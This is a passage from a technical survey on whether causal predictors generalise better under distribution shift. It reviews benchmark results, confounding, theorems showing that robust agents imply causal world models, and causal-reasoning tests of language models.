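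Other defences model the data in the causal direction, from label to image. A generative classifier learns how each class produces images and chooses the class that best explains a picture, much as Kilbertus and colleagues propose. Early tests suggested that such classifiers resist attacks. But in 2020, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues defeated all thirteen published defences they examined in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, including a generative classifier, by designing attacks for each one. Modelling in the causal direction did not protect that classifier, because its learned model of each class was approximate and an attacker could exploit the errors.

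## Do causal predictors do better on real data?

On real data, causal predictors have rarely beaten ordinary ones. Large comparisons on photographs and on tables of personal records both support this. Researchers now disagree mainly about whether to blame the theory, the choice of causal features or the tests.

### Image benchmarks

In 2020, Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz published DomainBed, a suite of image datasets for comparing methods of domain generalisation, which means training in several environments and predicting in a new one. Both had co-written the paper that introduced IRM. They compared IRM and other methods with ERM, and none did systematically better than ERM.

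*A Causal Inspired Early-Branching Structure for Domain Generalization* (2024) reports results with DomainBed's default settings. The environments are art, clip art, product pictures and real photographs. ERM averaged 60.6% accuracy and IRM 58.0%. CORAL, which makes the features from different environments statistically similar and doesn't look for causes, averaged 62.4%.

Engineers have to choose settings such as the weight of IRM's penalty, and they usually keep the version with the highest accuracy on held-out data from the training environments. On Colored MNIST, the colour rule is more accurate in those environments, so they would reject the shape rule even if IRM had found it. Choosing by accuracy in the new environment would avoid this problem, but in practice nobody has those labels. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations*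 (2022) reports better results from checking conditional independences instead of validation accuracy. IRM's poor results may therefore be partly due to how people chose among the trained networks.

Some methods beat ERM by a large margin on these benchmarks, but they don't try to identify causes. In *Why Domain Generalization Fail?*, Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025) cite ensembles, which combine several networks, and SWAD, which averages one network's weights from different points in training. Their explanation is that a network has to keep all the image's information about the causal features, and that penalizing differences between environments can remove some of it.

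If either the horns or the outline is enough to recognise every cow in training, a network that keeps only the horns can satisfy the penalty but fail on a hornless cow. Several networks trained separately are more likely to keep both cues between them. Vuong and colleagues add that nobody can verify whether a small set of environments is varied enough for methods such as IRM.

### Sixteen tasks with named features

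In a photograph, nobody can list which inputs are causes. Tables with named columns allow a more direct test. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, used 16 classification tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, each with data from different environments. They consulted published research, government institutions and a medical practitioner, and sorted the features as follows:

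- A causal feature almost certainly affects the target, and it is hard to argue that the target affects it.
- The arguably causal features include all the causal ones. They also include features whose influence may run both ways, and features that plausibly but not certainly affect the target.
- An anti-causal feature is almost certainly an effect of the target, and it is hard to argue for the reverse.

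The diabetes task is to predict whether someone has been diagnosed with diabetes, and the environments are racial groups. Nastl and Hardt counted 4 of the 25 features as causal: sex, education, marital status and former smoking. They counted 17 as arguably causal, including obesity, diet and exercise. Obesity, for example, raises the risk of diabetes, but insulin treatment can also lead to weight gain. Six features were anti-causal. Diabetes makes high blood pressure, heart disease and strokes more likely, and the cost of treatment encourages people to take out health insurance.

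For each set of features, the researchers trained boosted decision trees, neural networks and other models, and tuned them only on data from the training environments. The main experiments involved about 42,000 models. In all 16 tasks, the full set of features gave the best accuracy, within the margin of error, in both the training environments and the new ones. The arguably causal set did at least as well as the strictly causal set in every task.

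The size of the advantage varied by task. In the diabetes task, all the plotted accuracies, including that of a rule that gives everyone the same answer, were between roughly 87% and 88% in the training environment and between roughly 82% and 84% in the new one. In the income task, accuracies in the new environment varied much more, from about 60% to about 80%.

Causal predictors did not generally make up for their lower accuracy with a smaller drop in a new environment. In seven tasks, the drop was significantly larger for the causal features than for the full set. It was smaller only in predicting hospital deaths, where the model simply predicted the most common outcome. In 15 tasks, the drops for the arguably causal set and the full set were indistinguishable.

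Surprisingly, adding anti-causal features to the causal ones improved accuracy in the new environment in all five tasks that had them. A model that used only the anti-causal features did no better in the training environments than always giving the same answer, and in two of the five tasks it did extremely badly in the new environment. High blood pressure is weak evidence of diabetes by itself, but it can help to tell which of two people of the same age, weight and education has diabetes.

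Automatic methods did not improve on the experts' lists. IRM and four related methods need at least two training environments, which eight tasks provided. They did not beat standard models trained on the arguably causal features in any of the eight. Invariant causal prediction returned causes in only one of six tasks. PC, another search algorithm, returned some in four of 14. It listed weeks worked in the past year as a cause of unemployment, although this is more plausibly an effect.

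In case they had misclassified some features, Nastl and Hardt repeated the comparison after removing or adding one feature at a time. They also tried 500 random subsets of features for each task. Only the ASSISTments task, predicting whether a pupil will answer a question correctly, had subsets that clearly beat the full set. All of those subsets left out the skill that the question tests, such as rounding. That skill is one of the clearest causes in the study, so this result also counts against favouring causal features.

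Five hundred subsets are a small sample of the more than 33 million possible with 25 features, so some unusual subset might still do better. But the test makes it unlikely that the result depends on a few mistakes in the lists.

Nastl and Hardt say that their findings don't contradict the minimax theorem, because its assumptions probably don't hold for these data. They also suggest that using all the predictors works because the environments may contain the same kinds of people in different proportions, in which case the best classifier for one environment is the best for all. This is true if the proportions depend only on the inputs (covariate shift), but it can fail if they also depend on the label, as with the cough that became much weaker evidence of an infection once the infection was rarer.

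### Were the causal features stable?

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, reply that the features labelled causal were not as stable as the theory requires. They examined three tasks with the largest gaps between the causal and full feature sets: income, public health coverage and voting. Several features labelled causal showed large concept shift, including place of birth and race in the income data, and age and difficulties with sight or memory in the health coverage data. Many features outside the causal sets showed little or no shift, so a model that used them had reliable information that the causal predictor lacked.

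Machlanski and colleagues conclude that either the labels were wrong or there were unmeasured confounders. If the shifts were measured between the target and one feature at a time, there is another possible explanation. In theory, the target's relation to all its causes together is stable, but its relation to a single cause can change. Suppose that people receive a benefit exactly when they are over 65 and have a low income. If 30% of people over 65 have a low income in one state and 60% in another, someone over 65 has a 30% chance of receiving the benefit in the first state and 60% in the second. Age alone therefore shows a large concept shift, even though it is a cause and the rule is the same in both states.

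They also simulated data in which causal features win:

y = ax + s(b·r) + noise

Here x is the causal feature, r is a list of features labeled non-causal, and s is 1 in training. The predictor that used everything was more accurate when s stayed at 1 in the test, but the predictor that used only x was more accurate when s changed to −1.

If x and r are independent with mean 0, the full set is better as long as s is above one half. As with the blood reading, the relation can weaken considerably before dropping r helps. If we read the equation as structural, r is itself a cause of y, and its effect changes. In that case, the simulation demonstrates the value of stable features, whether or not they are causes.

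This reply explains the failure but doesn't support the practical claim. Machlanski and colleagues did not show that a corrected list of causes would have beaten the full set of features, and Nastl and Hardt's results with changed lists give little reason to expect it. Anyone who can measure which relations are stable can select features on that basis, without knowing which are causes. Otherwise they have to rely on expert judgement, which is what Nastl and Hardt tested.

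### Shifts in hidden confounders

Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, blame unrecorded confounders. If a hidden variable U affects both the inputs and the target, a change in the distribution of U can alter the inputs, the label frequencies and the relation between inputs and target at once. In the food stamps task, for example, a state's economic policies may affect both household income and who receives food stamps.

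A small example shows what this does to a causal predictor. Let U be the severity of a hospital's cases, X the nursing care a patient receives and Y the patient's recovery, each measured relative to an average:

X := U + N₁
Y := X − 2U + N₂

The noise terms are independent and have variance 1. The two training hospitals are equally large, with U = −3 and U = 3. Within each hospital, one more unit of care goes with one more unit of recovery. But in the pooled data the slope is −0.8, because the hospital with the harder cases provides more care and still has worse outcomes. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

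We now add a triage score W, which measures U with an error of variance 0.25 and has no effect on recovery. The table gives mean squared errors in training and in a new hospital with U = 6.

| Predictor | Training hospitals | New hospital |
|---|---|---|
| The true causal effect of care, without U | 37 | 145 |
| Regression on care alone | 4.6 | 5.7 |
| Regression on care and the triage score | 1.8 | 1.8 |
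| Care and the hospital's average level of care | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The true causal effect is the worst predictor because it leaves out U. The triage score helps because it carries information about U, even though it is neither a cause nor an effect of recovery. The hospital's average level of care also carries information about U, and one can compute it for a new hospital without knowing any patient outcomes there.

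Reddy and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations. Ordinary regression learned a slope with the wrong sign, and IRM behaved similarly. Adding summary statistics for each environment corrected the sign, and adding a proxy for U improved the predictions further.

Their general argument uses mutual information, written I(A; B), which measures how much one variable reveals about another. They claim that if U affects both X and Y, and X causes Y or Y causes X, then

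I(Y; Ŷ) = I(φ(X); Y | E) − I(φ(X); Y | Ŷ)

where Ŷ is the prediction, φ(X) the learned features and E the environment. The first term on the right is what the features reveal about the target within environments. The second is what the prediction leaves unused. On this account, a learner should model each environment's own relation between inputs and target, for example with a separate expert for each, and not insist on one rule for all. The formula also appears in the slides for a 2026 conference version, *When Shifts Happen*.

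The formula fails as a general theorem. Suppose two hospitals are the same size, a feature and the target each match the hospital 90% of the time, and the feature has only a tiny effect on the target. In the pooled data, the feature provides about 0.32 bits of information about the target, because both reflect the hospital. Within a hospital, it provides almost none. The formula would then imply that any prediction carries almost no information about the target, but a simple one clearly carries more. The hospital example with the triage score doesn't depend on this formula, so it still supports the case for proxies.

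The evidence that hidden confounding is common in real data is also weak. Reddy and colleagues estimated the concept shift in eight datasets, and seven of the estimates are between about 1.9 and 2.1. For a target with two possible values, such as a diagnosis of diabetes, concept shift can't exceed one bit, so something must be wrong with the estimates. Even if every kind of shift were present, that wouldn't prove that a hidden confounder caused them, since the mechanism for the target could have changed instead.

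Their accuracy results are more useful. They used Nastl and Hardt's feature sets but averaged each method's accuracy over five random choices of settings instead of tuning it. Group DRO concentrates on the group with the largest error, and VREx penalises differences in error between environments.

| Method | Causal | Arguably causal | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (decision trees) | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
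| Neural network | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% |
| Group DRO | 69.6% | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| IRM | 61.2% | 63.0% | 64.9% |
| VREx | 56.6% | 63.5% | 63.1% |

These are average accuracies in new environments. The strictly causal features gave the lowest accuracy with every method. The arguably causal set slightly beat the full set with three of the five methods, so the advantage of using all features is less consistent than Nastl and Hardt's results suggest. But XGBoost with all features was the most accurate combination.

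If Reddy and colleagues are right about why causal predictors fail, causal theory helps explain the failure. The practical lesson is to record more variables that carry information about the hidden confounder, whether or not they affect the target. This is nearly the opposite of using only the target's causes.

### What a few labelled examples can add

The hospital example used unlabelled patients to learn about the new environment. Often a few labelled ones are available too. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, ask how much causal knowledge adds in that case. Their example is a simplified model of skin cancer, with two causes (genetic predisposition and exposure to the sun) and two symptoms:

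Y := X₁ + X₂ + U_Y
X₃ := Y + U₃ + shift
X₄ := Y + U₄

All noise terms have variance 1. In the new population, X₁, X₂ and X₃ each receive a shift of size t, while the mechanism for X₄ stays the same. The table gives the mean squared errors of predictors trained on the old population.

| Shift t | All four features | Causes and X₄ | Causes alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 1 |
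| 2 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.33 | 0.50 | 1 |

The full set is best until t reaches about 1.22, and it beats the causes alone until t reaches about 2.45. If two old populations differ only in X₁, invariant causal prediction returns only X₁. A predictor based on X₁ alone isn't stable in the new population, because X₂ shifts there, and its error is 2 + t².

Labelled examples from the new population can help to choose among the candidates. How many it takes depends on the risk margin Δ, which is the difference between the error of a candidate and the error of the best one in the new population. With the full set and the stable set {X₁, X₂, X₄} as candidates,

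Δ = |t²/9 − 1/6|

Kostin and colleagues prove that, for linear models, it is enough to have on the order of 1/Δ examples times the logarithm of the number of candidates. The proof assumes plenty of data from the old population and at least one good candidate, and it requires a minimum number of examples that grows roughly in proportion to the number of features. 1/Δ is about 4 at t = 2 and about 47 at t = 1.3, where the two candidates are almost equally good. These numbers indicate only the scale because they leave out constant factors.

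Simply choosing the candidate with the smallest error on the new examples can require on the order of 1/Δ² of them. For a margin of 0.01, that means 10,000 instead of 100. The more efficient procedure works as follows:

1. Fit a model to half of the new examples, and discard every candidate whose predictions are too far from it.
2. If no candidate remains, use the fitted model.
3. Otherwise, combine the remaining candidates with the help of the other half, and discard those too far from the combination.
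4. Repeat step 3 until the list stops shrinking.

The initial comparison guards against negative transfer, which means doing worse with the old data than without them. If the margins are large enough, the procedure matches the best candidate.

A matching lower bound shows that the dependence on Δ is unavoidable. With two candidates and far fewer than 1/Δ new examples, every learner faces some cases where it has a constant chance of an excess error of at least Δ/8, even with unlimited data from the old population. In those cases, the learner can't reliably use causal knowledge to identify the better candidate. When the margin is small, however, choosing the wrong candidate adds little error.

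In this theory, causal knowledge helps by shortening the list of candidate feature subsets. Four features have 16 subsets, and a complete causal diagram that marks where the shifts occur reduces the list to the stable set, plus the full set as a safeguard. In simulations with four or eight new examples, the shorter list helped mainly when the shift was medium-sized, because a wrong choice then hurt predictions but a few examples couldn't reveal it. When the shift was small, the procedure chose the full set from every list. When it was large, the unstable candidates did so badly that the procedure rejected them even if it started with all 16 subsets.

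Kostin and colleagues also tested the procedure on sensor readings from a physical light tunnel, where experimenters had intervened on known parts, and on the expression of ten genes. The light tunnel test used feature sets that were stable across three old environments. In the gene data, no set passed the stability test, so the researchers started with all 512 subsets of the nine input genes. The gene experiment therefore tests the selection procedure but provides little evidence about the value of causal knowledge.

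### Are the shifts in benchmarks strong enough?

In the skin cancer example, the full set of predictors does better until the shift exceeds 1.22 standard deviations of the noise, so causal predictors would look useless on a benchmark with milder shifts. Salaudeen and colleagues discussed a stricter condition in 2024, under which the spurious correlation has to reverse. Machlanski and colleagues cite this condition as an example of how large a shift may have to be before a causal predictor has an advantage.

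In Colored MNIST, a rule based on colour would still narrowly beat the best rule based on shape if colour's accuracy fell from 85% in training to 76% in a new environment. Shape does better on the benchmark only because its designers reversed the link between colour and label in the test set.

In a pattern called "accuracy on the line", models that do better in the training environment also do better in the new one, and the relationship is nearly linear. On a benchmark with this pattern, a spurious feature that raises accuracy in training will usually raise it in the new environment too, so avoiding the feature won't improve a learner's score. Nastl and Hardt's tasks partly resemble this pattern, since the feature set that did best in training also did best in the new environment.

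Image benchmarks may lack the relevant kind of shift. *Spawrious* (2023) notes that, apart from Colored MNIST, the DomainBed datasets don't include explicit spurious correlations between environments and labels. *Correct-N-Contrast* (2022) similarly notes that in standard benchmarks, environment-specific features don't themselves correlate with the classes. For example, if every class appears in both photographs and sketches, knowing that a picture is a sketch doesn't help to classify it. A network may still fail on a new style, but not because it learned to predict the label from the style.

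DomainBed's result is therefore weak evidence about spurious correlations like the one between cows and grass. But it would be circular to accept only benchmarks in which a correlation reverses, because the reversal guarantees that a predictor without the spurious feature will look good. How often such reversals occur is an empirical question, and Nastl and Hardt hold that those who recommend causal methods should have to find real examples.

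A strong shift doesn't guarantee success either. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) added artificial spurious correlations to clinical data. Domain generalisation methods did significantly better than ERM only when the correlation was extreme and then reversed, which pushed ERM below chance. Even then, they did much worse than a model trained on data without the added correlation, so they had not learned to ignore the spurious feature.

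### Where causal models have won

The clearest successes of causal predictors are in their accuracy in the worst environment. The method in *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* tries to separate causal from anti-causal mechanisms. On real datasets, its average accuracy was about as good as that of other leading methods, but its accuracy in the worst environment was the highest of the methods compared. The minimax theorem gives reason to expect this kind of advantage. Nastl and Hardt also mention promising results from a causal method on the animal photographs of Terra Incognita.

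They also point to two medical problems in which causal methods may help: predicting deaths in hospital after a change in the clinical information system, and predicting who will die of pneumonia outside hospital. In a well-known set of hospital records, pneumonia patients with asthma died less often than others because doctors gave them more intensive care. A model trained on those records would treat asthma as a sign of low risk, and if doctors used it to decide whom to send home, patients with asthma would lose the care that had protected them. This is a specific reason to expect the correlation to reverse, and most of the 16 tabular tasks seem to lack one.

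Evidence from generative models, which learn to produce or reconstruct data, is mixed. In *Towards Understanding When Causal Structure Improves Robustness*, Benhamza, Clausel and Tami (2026) compared standard models with versions that include a causal diagram of their hidden variables. They applied 16 kinds of disturbance at five levels of severity to simulated pictures of a pendulum and to photographs of faces, then measured how much the reconstructed pictures changed.

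On the pendulum pictures, the standard models were more robust to most disturbances, although one causal model with non-linear equations did better than its standard counterpart. On the faces, the causal models were more robust. Benhamza and colleagues relate these differences to how disturbances spread through the causal diagram. If A is the matrix of the arrows' strengths, the total influence along all paths is

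P = (I − Aᵀ)⁻¹

and their guarantee of robustness becomes weaker as the largest singular value of P increases. With no arrows, this value is 1. With two variables and a single arrow of strength 1, it is about 1.62, because a disturbance to the cause also reaches the effect. A causal diagram can therefore amplify errors as well as organise knowledge.

The diagram alone can't explain the results, since the outcomes were opposite even though the value was 1.71 for both sets of pictures. Benhamza and colleagues attribute the rest to how sensitive each model's other parts are to small changes. Their test also measures the stability of reconstructions, not the accuracy of predictions. Many disturbances to a picture also don't correspond to an intervention on any variable in the diagram.

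## Do trained systems come to learn causal structure on their own?

Benhamza and colleagues supplied the causal diagram themselves and built their models around it. A system trained under enough different conditions might learn causal structure on its own. Two theorems from Google DeepMind show that a system cannot have certain kinds of competence without an accurate model of its environment. Neither theorem implies that ordinary training will produce such a model, and researchers disagree about whether more data would be enough.

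### The theorem on robust agents

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) consider an agent that makes one decision and receives a utility, a number that measures how well things turned out. The utility depends on the decision and on an environment of causally connected variables. Before it decides, the agent learns which intervention someone has made on the environment. Its regret is the gap between its expected utility and that of the best possible policy in the same changed environment.

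The theorem covers "local" interventions, which replace a variable's value with some function of that value alone, such as fixing the variable, adding a constant to it, or turning every yes into a no. It also covers random mixtures of these. Richens and Everitt leave out interventions that make one variable depend on another, because making Y depend on X is incoherent if Y already causes X.

There are two main assumptions:

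- The decision does not affect the environmental variables that determine the utility. A diagnosis usually meets this condition, but a robot that moves things around does not.
- No single policy is best for every distribution of the environment. Otherwise the agent could be robust without knowing anything.

They also assume that each variable has finitely many values, that the variables include all common causes, and that whoever reconstructs the model knows the utility function.

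For almost all such tasks, the optimal policies under all mixtures of local interventions determine the whole causal diagram upstream of the utility, along with the joint distribution of its variables. If the agent's regret is at most δ, its policies determine an approximate model, which may omit weak arrows. The model's errors grow in proportion to δ when δ is small. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to find low-regret policies.

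"Almost all" excludes finely balanced cases. For example, a variable might change how much the utility varies without changing its average, so an agent that maximises the average would never need to know about that variable.

### Reading a causal model off an agent's choices

The proof reconstructs the model by finding the points at which the agent changes its mind. Suppose that an agent must decide whether to treat a patient it can't examine. It scores 1 for treating a sick patient or leaving a healthy one alone, and 0 otherwise. Its best choice is therefore to treat whenever the probability of illness is above 50%. An observer who never sees a patient wants to find out from the agent's decisions whether a toxin causes the illness:

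1. The observer announces that someone has exposed the patient to the toxin. The agent treats.
2. The observer announces that someone has made the patient healthy. The agent does not treat.
3. The observer announces a mixture, with exposure at probability q and the healthy intervention otherwise, and gradually raises q. The agent starts to treat at q = 0.625.
4. At that point both choices are equally good, so the probability of illness is 50%. Only the exposure could have led to illness, so 0.625 × P(ill | do(exposed)) = 0.5, which gives 80%.

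The observer then repeats the procedure for a patient deliberately kept away from the toxin, mixing in an intervention that makes the patient ill. If the agent stops treating at q = 0.556, the risk without exposure is 10%. Exposure therefore causes the illness. If the illness caused the exposure, or the two only shared a cause, the risk would be the same whether exposure was forced or prevented.

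If the same method gives an overall risk of 24% when nobody interferes with exposure, the observer can work out the share of exposed patients, e. It must satisfy 0.8e + 0.1(1 − e) = 0.24, so 20% of patients are exposed. The full proof works backwards in the same way, from the direct causes of the utility to their causes, and so on up the diagram.

If the agent is imperfect, the observer can estimate the risks only approximately. An agent with a regret of up to 0.05 might switch anywhere between q = 0.594 and q = 0.656 in step 3, so the observer would estimate the 80% risk as anything from 76% to 84%. The observer could miss a toxin that raised the risk only from 10% to 11%. Richens and Everitt used their procedure to recover causal models in 1,000 simulated environments, each with two hidden variables.

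### Why training may fall short

The theorem assumes an agent that is already robust, but training may never produce one. As Richens and Everitt point out, no agent can learn a causal model that its training data do not determine. For example, the earlier models A and B have opposite arrows between X and Y but generate the same data. Once someone sets X to 3, the two models' predictions of Y differ by 3, so learning the wrong model adds 9 to an agent's squared error.

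The theorem also assumes extreme robustness, to every mixture of local interventions on every relevant variable. The models in Nastl and Hardt's 16 tasks faced only a few particular shifts, so their success with non-causal features does not conflict with the theorem. Richens and Everitt expect an agent with low regret under fewer shifts to still have some causal knowledge, but less than the full diagram.

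An Alignment Forum post, *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, objects that the agent receives the intervention directly as an input, whereas real agents have to detect changes through their senses. Richens and Everitt answer that knowing the shift makes the task easier, so the harder task requires at least the same knowledge. That is correct, but having to detect the shift makes the theorem's conditions harder to meet in practice. In the example, an agent that could neither examine the patient nor hear about the intervention could not tell when to switch.

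The post also objects to the term "world model", because the theorem concerns only behaviour. A table listing the best decision for every possible intervention would pass the test, although nothing in it would work like a causal diagram. There is separate evidence that some networks do use internal models. Richens and Everitt cite a study of a GPT model that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The model had an internal representation of the board, and when researchers edited that representation, the predicted moves changed to match, even for boards outside the training distribution.

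The assumption that an agent's decisions don't affect its environment was a serious restriction, since most robots and many software agents are built to change their environment. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) prove a version of the result without this assumption in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*.

### General agents and world models

A second theorem concerns agents that pursue many goals in one unchanging environment. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) assume that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent can see the current state, and that it can reach any state from any other through some sequence of actions. A world model here is an estimate of P(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′.

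A goal can be a sequence of up to n subgoals, such as the steps of a repair, or a choice between such sequences. The agent has a failure rate of δ if it achieves every goal with at least 1 − δ times the highest possible probability. Its choices then determine each transition probability P to within

√[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

Suppose that pushing a stuck door opens it half the time, and δ is 0.1. If the agent can handle goals with 51 subgoals, its choices determine this probability to within 0.105. With 501 subgoals, the margin shrinks to 0.033. For rare events, the margin is larger relative to the probability. If a push opened the door once in 1,000 attempts, the margin for 51 subgoals would be 0.0067, more than six times the probability.

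As in the earlier proof, an observer offers the agent a series of choices between two goals. For example, the agent might choose between having the door open at most 40 times in 100 pushes and having it open more than 40 times. If each goal requires a different first action, that action reveals which goal the agent chose. As the observer raises the cut-off, a competent agent switches from the "more than" goal to the "at most" goal near the true average of 50.

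The result does not apply to agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. An agent trying to open a door on its next move needs to know only that pushing works better than pulling, not how often either works. Richens and colleagues prove that even perfect choices of this kind reveal nothing useful about the size of the probabilities. In their experiments with longer goals, the recovered model's error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n. They could recover accurate models even from agents that strongly violated the theorem's assumptions about competence.

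This world model covers the effects of the agent's own actions while the environment's mechanisms stay the same. It doesn't have to include the full causal diagram that the 2024 theorem requires. Suppose a switch both lights and warms a room. The transition probabilities are the same whether the lamp gives off the heat or the switch also turns on a heater. An agent could do well without knowing which is true, then fail when someone installs a cooler bulb. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment.

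### Does more data cure causal confusion?

Large models train mostly on a fixed collection of text or images, and neither theorem establishes what they learn from it. Some researchers argue that such models can remain causally confused (wrong about what causes what) no matter how much data they receive.

Medical records illustrate the argument. Suppose half of a hospital's patients are severely ill and the rest are mildly ill. Doctors give a drug to 90% of the severe cases and 10% of the mild ones. The drug reduces the death rate from 40% to 30% in severe cases and from 10% to 5% in mild ones. The records do not include severity.

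| | Deaths in the hospital's records | Deaths if doctors assigned the drug at random |
|---|---|---|
| Drug | 27.5% | 17.5% |
| No drug | 13% | 25% |

A system that minimises its average error will converge on the figures in the first column, and more records will only make its estimates more precise. Its forecasts will be accurate as long as doctors prescribe in the same way. But if it chooses treatments by these figures, it will withhold a drug that saves lives. Letting a predictor make decisions therefore causes a distribution shift, because its actions break the link between severity and treatment.

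Adding other hospitals does not solve the problem. If only 20% of the patients in a second hospital are severely ill, 22.3% of those who take the drug there will die. Pooling the same number of patients from each hospital gives a death rate of 25.7%, which is wrong for both. A system that knows where each record comes from can learn both hospitals' figures, but neither is what the death rate would be if everyone were given the drug.

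One reply is that large datasets often reveal the hidden variable. For example, a network could learn to infer severity from a doctor's notes that mention intensive care. This would help, but the notes could not rule out other hidden causes.

A stronger reply is that text contains interventional data as well as observational data. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) point out that experimental data in a scientific paper are still interventional for someone who only reads it. A report of a randomised trial would contain the second column of the table. To predict both hospital records and trial reports well, a language model has to learn both columns and when each applies. The model can therefore learn the causal fact as well as the misleading correlation, and its answer about what to prescribe depends on which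 of the two it uses.

The third reply is that systems increasingly learn from their own actions. A system that tries both treatments and observes the results is running an experiment, and a small amount of such training might be enough to correct a model that has already learned a great deal from text. But the new training has to include real alternatives. If engineers only keep training the system on new records, it may replace an old spurious correlation with a new one.

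The sceptical argument is sound for data that come only from passive observation and omit a common cause. Internet data do not fit that description well, so the argument does not show that scaling must fail. The replies show only that the necessary information is often available, and we need experiments to find out whether a network uses it.

### Learning to experiment from records

Lampinen and colleagues tested whether an agent can learn how to experiment by imitating someone else's experiments. Their simplest task has five variables, A to E, with new causal connections in every episode. In its first five moves, the agent can set any variable to 4 or −4 and see how the others respond. It then receives a goal, such as making E as large as possible.

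The agent trained only by imitating an expert's recorded moves. The expert intervened on each variable in turn, worked out how the variables were connected, and chose the best action. The records came from 1,277 possible causal structures, and D did not affect E, even indirectly, in any of them. In the test episodes, E depended mainly on D.

The agent earned nearly the maximum reward in these episodes. Its choices matched the optimal ones more closely than they matched any of four simpler rules, such as repeating the move that had produced the highest value of E or relying on correlations. It could therefore discover and use a kind of causal link absent from its training data.

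Two further tests showed that this depended on both experimentation and the variety of training structures. When the researchers replaced the experimental phase with passive observation, the agent did much worse, even on structures of the kind it had trained on. With 428 training structures instead of 1,277, the agent generalised less well, and with 195 it did poorly and began to overfit.

Agents can also learn which experiments are worth doing. In a version with ten variables, a cue marked the five relevant ones. The agent learned to intervene once on each of those and ignore the rest. It did this even for combinations it had never seen together.

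Explanations can act as an inductive bias when the data are ambiguous. In another task, the rewarded object had a unique colour, shape and texture, so the rewards could not show which property mattered. The researchers also trained agents to predict a sentence explaining each reward. Agents whose explanations mentioned shape later chose the object with the unique shape, and those whose explanations mentioned texture chose the one with the unique texture. Explanations that mentioned the wrong property would have steered agents just as effectively, so their value depends on whoever writes them.

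Finally, Lampinen and colleagues tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained only to predict the next word. In a text game, the model could change an object's colour, shape or texture and learn whether choosing that object brought a reward. After three such experiments, it had to pick the right object from a new set. The prompt contained four example games in which the rewarded property was always one of the same two, while the test game rewarded the third.

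The model succeeded with the new property only when the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning. The researchers had also picked the best of ten prompts, using practice games with the two familiar properties. The model did worse when the expert in the examples stopped experimenting as soon as it found the answer, and drastically worse when the new property was texture, which came last in the expert's order.

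These results refute the claim that a passive learner can never acquire a general method for finding causes. They are weaker evidence about ordinary language models. The agents repeatedly saw experts carry out a complete, well-chosen set of experiments on a few variables without feedback loops. Internet text describes many experiments, but it also includes many causal claims based only on correlation.

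### Known facts and new inferences in language models

A language model can correctly answer that smoking causes cancer because the claim appears in many documents. Richens and Everitt note that by 2023 large models had the best scores on tests of causal reasoning, but researchers disputed whether the models were really reasoning. Critics called them "causal parrots" that repeat causal claims from their training text.

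Asking a model about events after its training data ended is one way to separate recall from inference. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which performance dropped sharply on such questions. The drop suggests that much of the earlier success came from recall, although unfamiliar subject matter could also have made the questions harder.

Researchers can test models on causal puzzles that known facts won't solve by using the blicket detector, a box that lights up when someone places the right blocks, called blickets, on it. A model may have read about blickets, but not about which blocks work in a newly invented puzzle. The rule can be disjunctive, so that any one blicket sets off the detector, or conjunctive, so that it takes two together. *Towards Understanding How Machines Can Learn Causal Overhypotheses* (2022) asked language models which blocks were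 blickets and which of two earlier detectors a new one resembled. In some versions the examples did not settle the second question, so the right answer was to be unsure. According to *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning*, models of that period such as GPT-3 and PaLM could not work out causal structure from observations alone.

By 2025, the results were more mixed. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* describes a study from that year in which language-model agents reliably identified disjunctive rules but failed on conjunctive ones. Adults have a similar bias, while young children are more open to both rules. In *Learning Causal Overhypotheses through Exploration in Children and Computational Models* (2022), children took almost the same number of actions with conjunctive machines (12.45) as with disjunctive ones (12.39).

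If blocks A and B each do nothing alone, someone with this bias toward the disjunctive rule will conclude too soon that neither is a blicket and may never try them together. The models could have picked up the bias from human writing, or from a world in which one cause is usually enough, but we can't tell which from the pattern of errors alone.

More recent models do better when they can choose their own tests. *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (2026) compared people and language models on a similar machine with 32 possible explanations. Both the adults and the stronger models chose tests that systematically ruled out explanations, and needed considerably more tests when the rule was conjunctive.

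Conjunctive rules are in principle no harder than disjunctive ones. With four blocks and two blickets, testing each block alone identifies the blickets under a disjunctive rule in four tests. Under a conjunctive rule, four tests are also enough if each uses three blocks and leaves out a different one, because the machine stays off only when a blicket is missing. If people and models take longer with conjunctive rules, they probably start with tests that suit disjunctive ones.

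Progress also seems to depend on model size. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* reports that on BabyReasoningBench, a 2026 set of tests that includes blicket puzzles, small language models improved with scale but still could not revise their hypotheses nearly as flexibly as the tests require. A model that keeps its first guess may also choose tests that can only confirm it. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) measures this tendency by having a model alternate between guesses and tests for 45 turns, then comparing the number of tests that fit its current guess with the number that don't.

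Blicket puzzles measure inference on new data, but they do not test whether a model is biased towards causes over coincidences. The machine follows a fixed rule, and when the model places the blocks itself, there is no hidden common cause to rule out. The hospital records would be a better test, because a model with a bias towards causes should account for how ill the patients were before it advises against the drug.

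## Would a bias towards causes help a system learn the intended goal?

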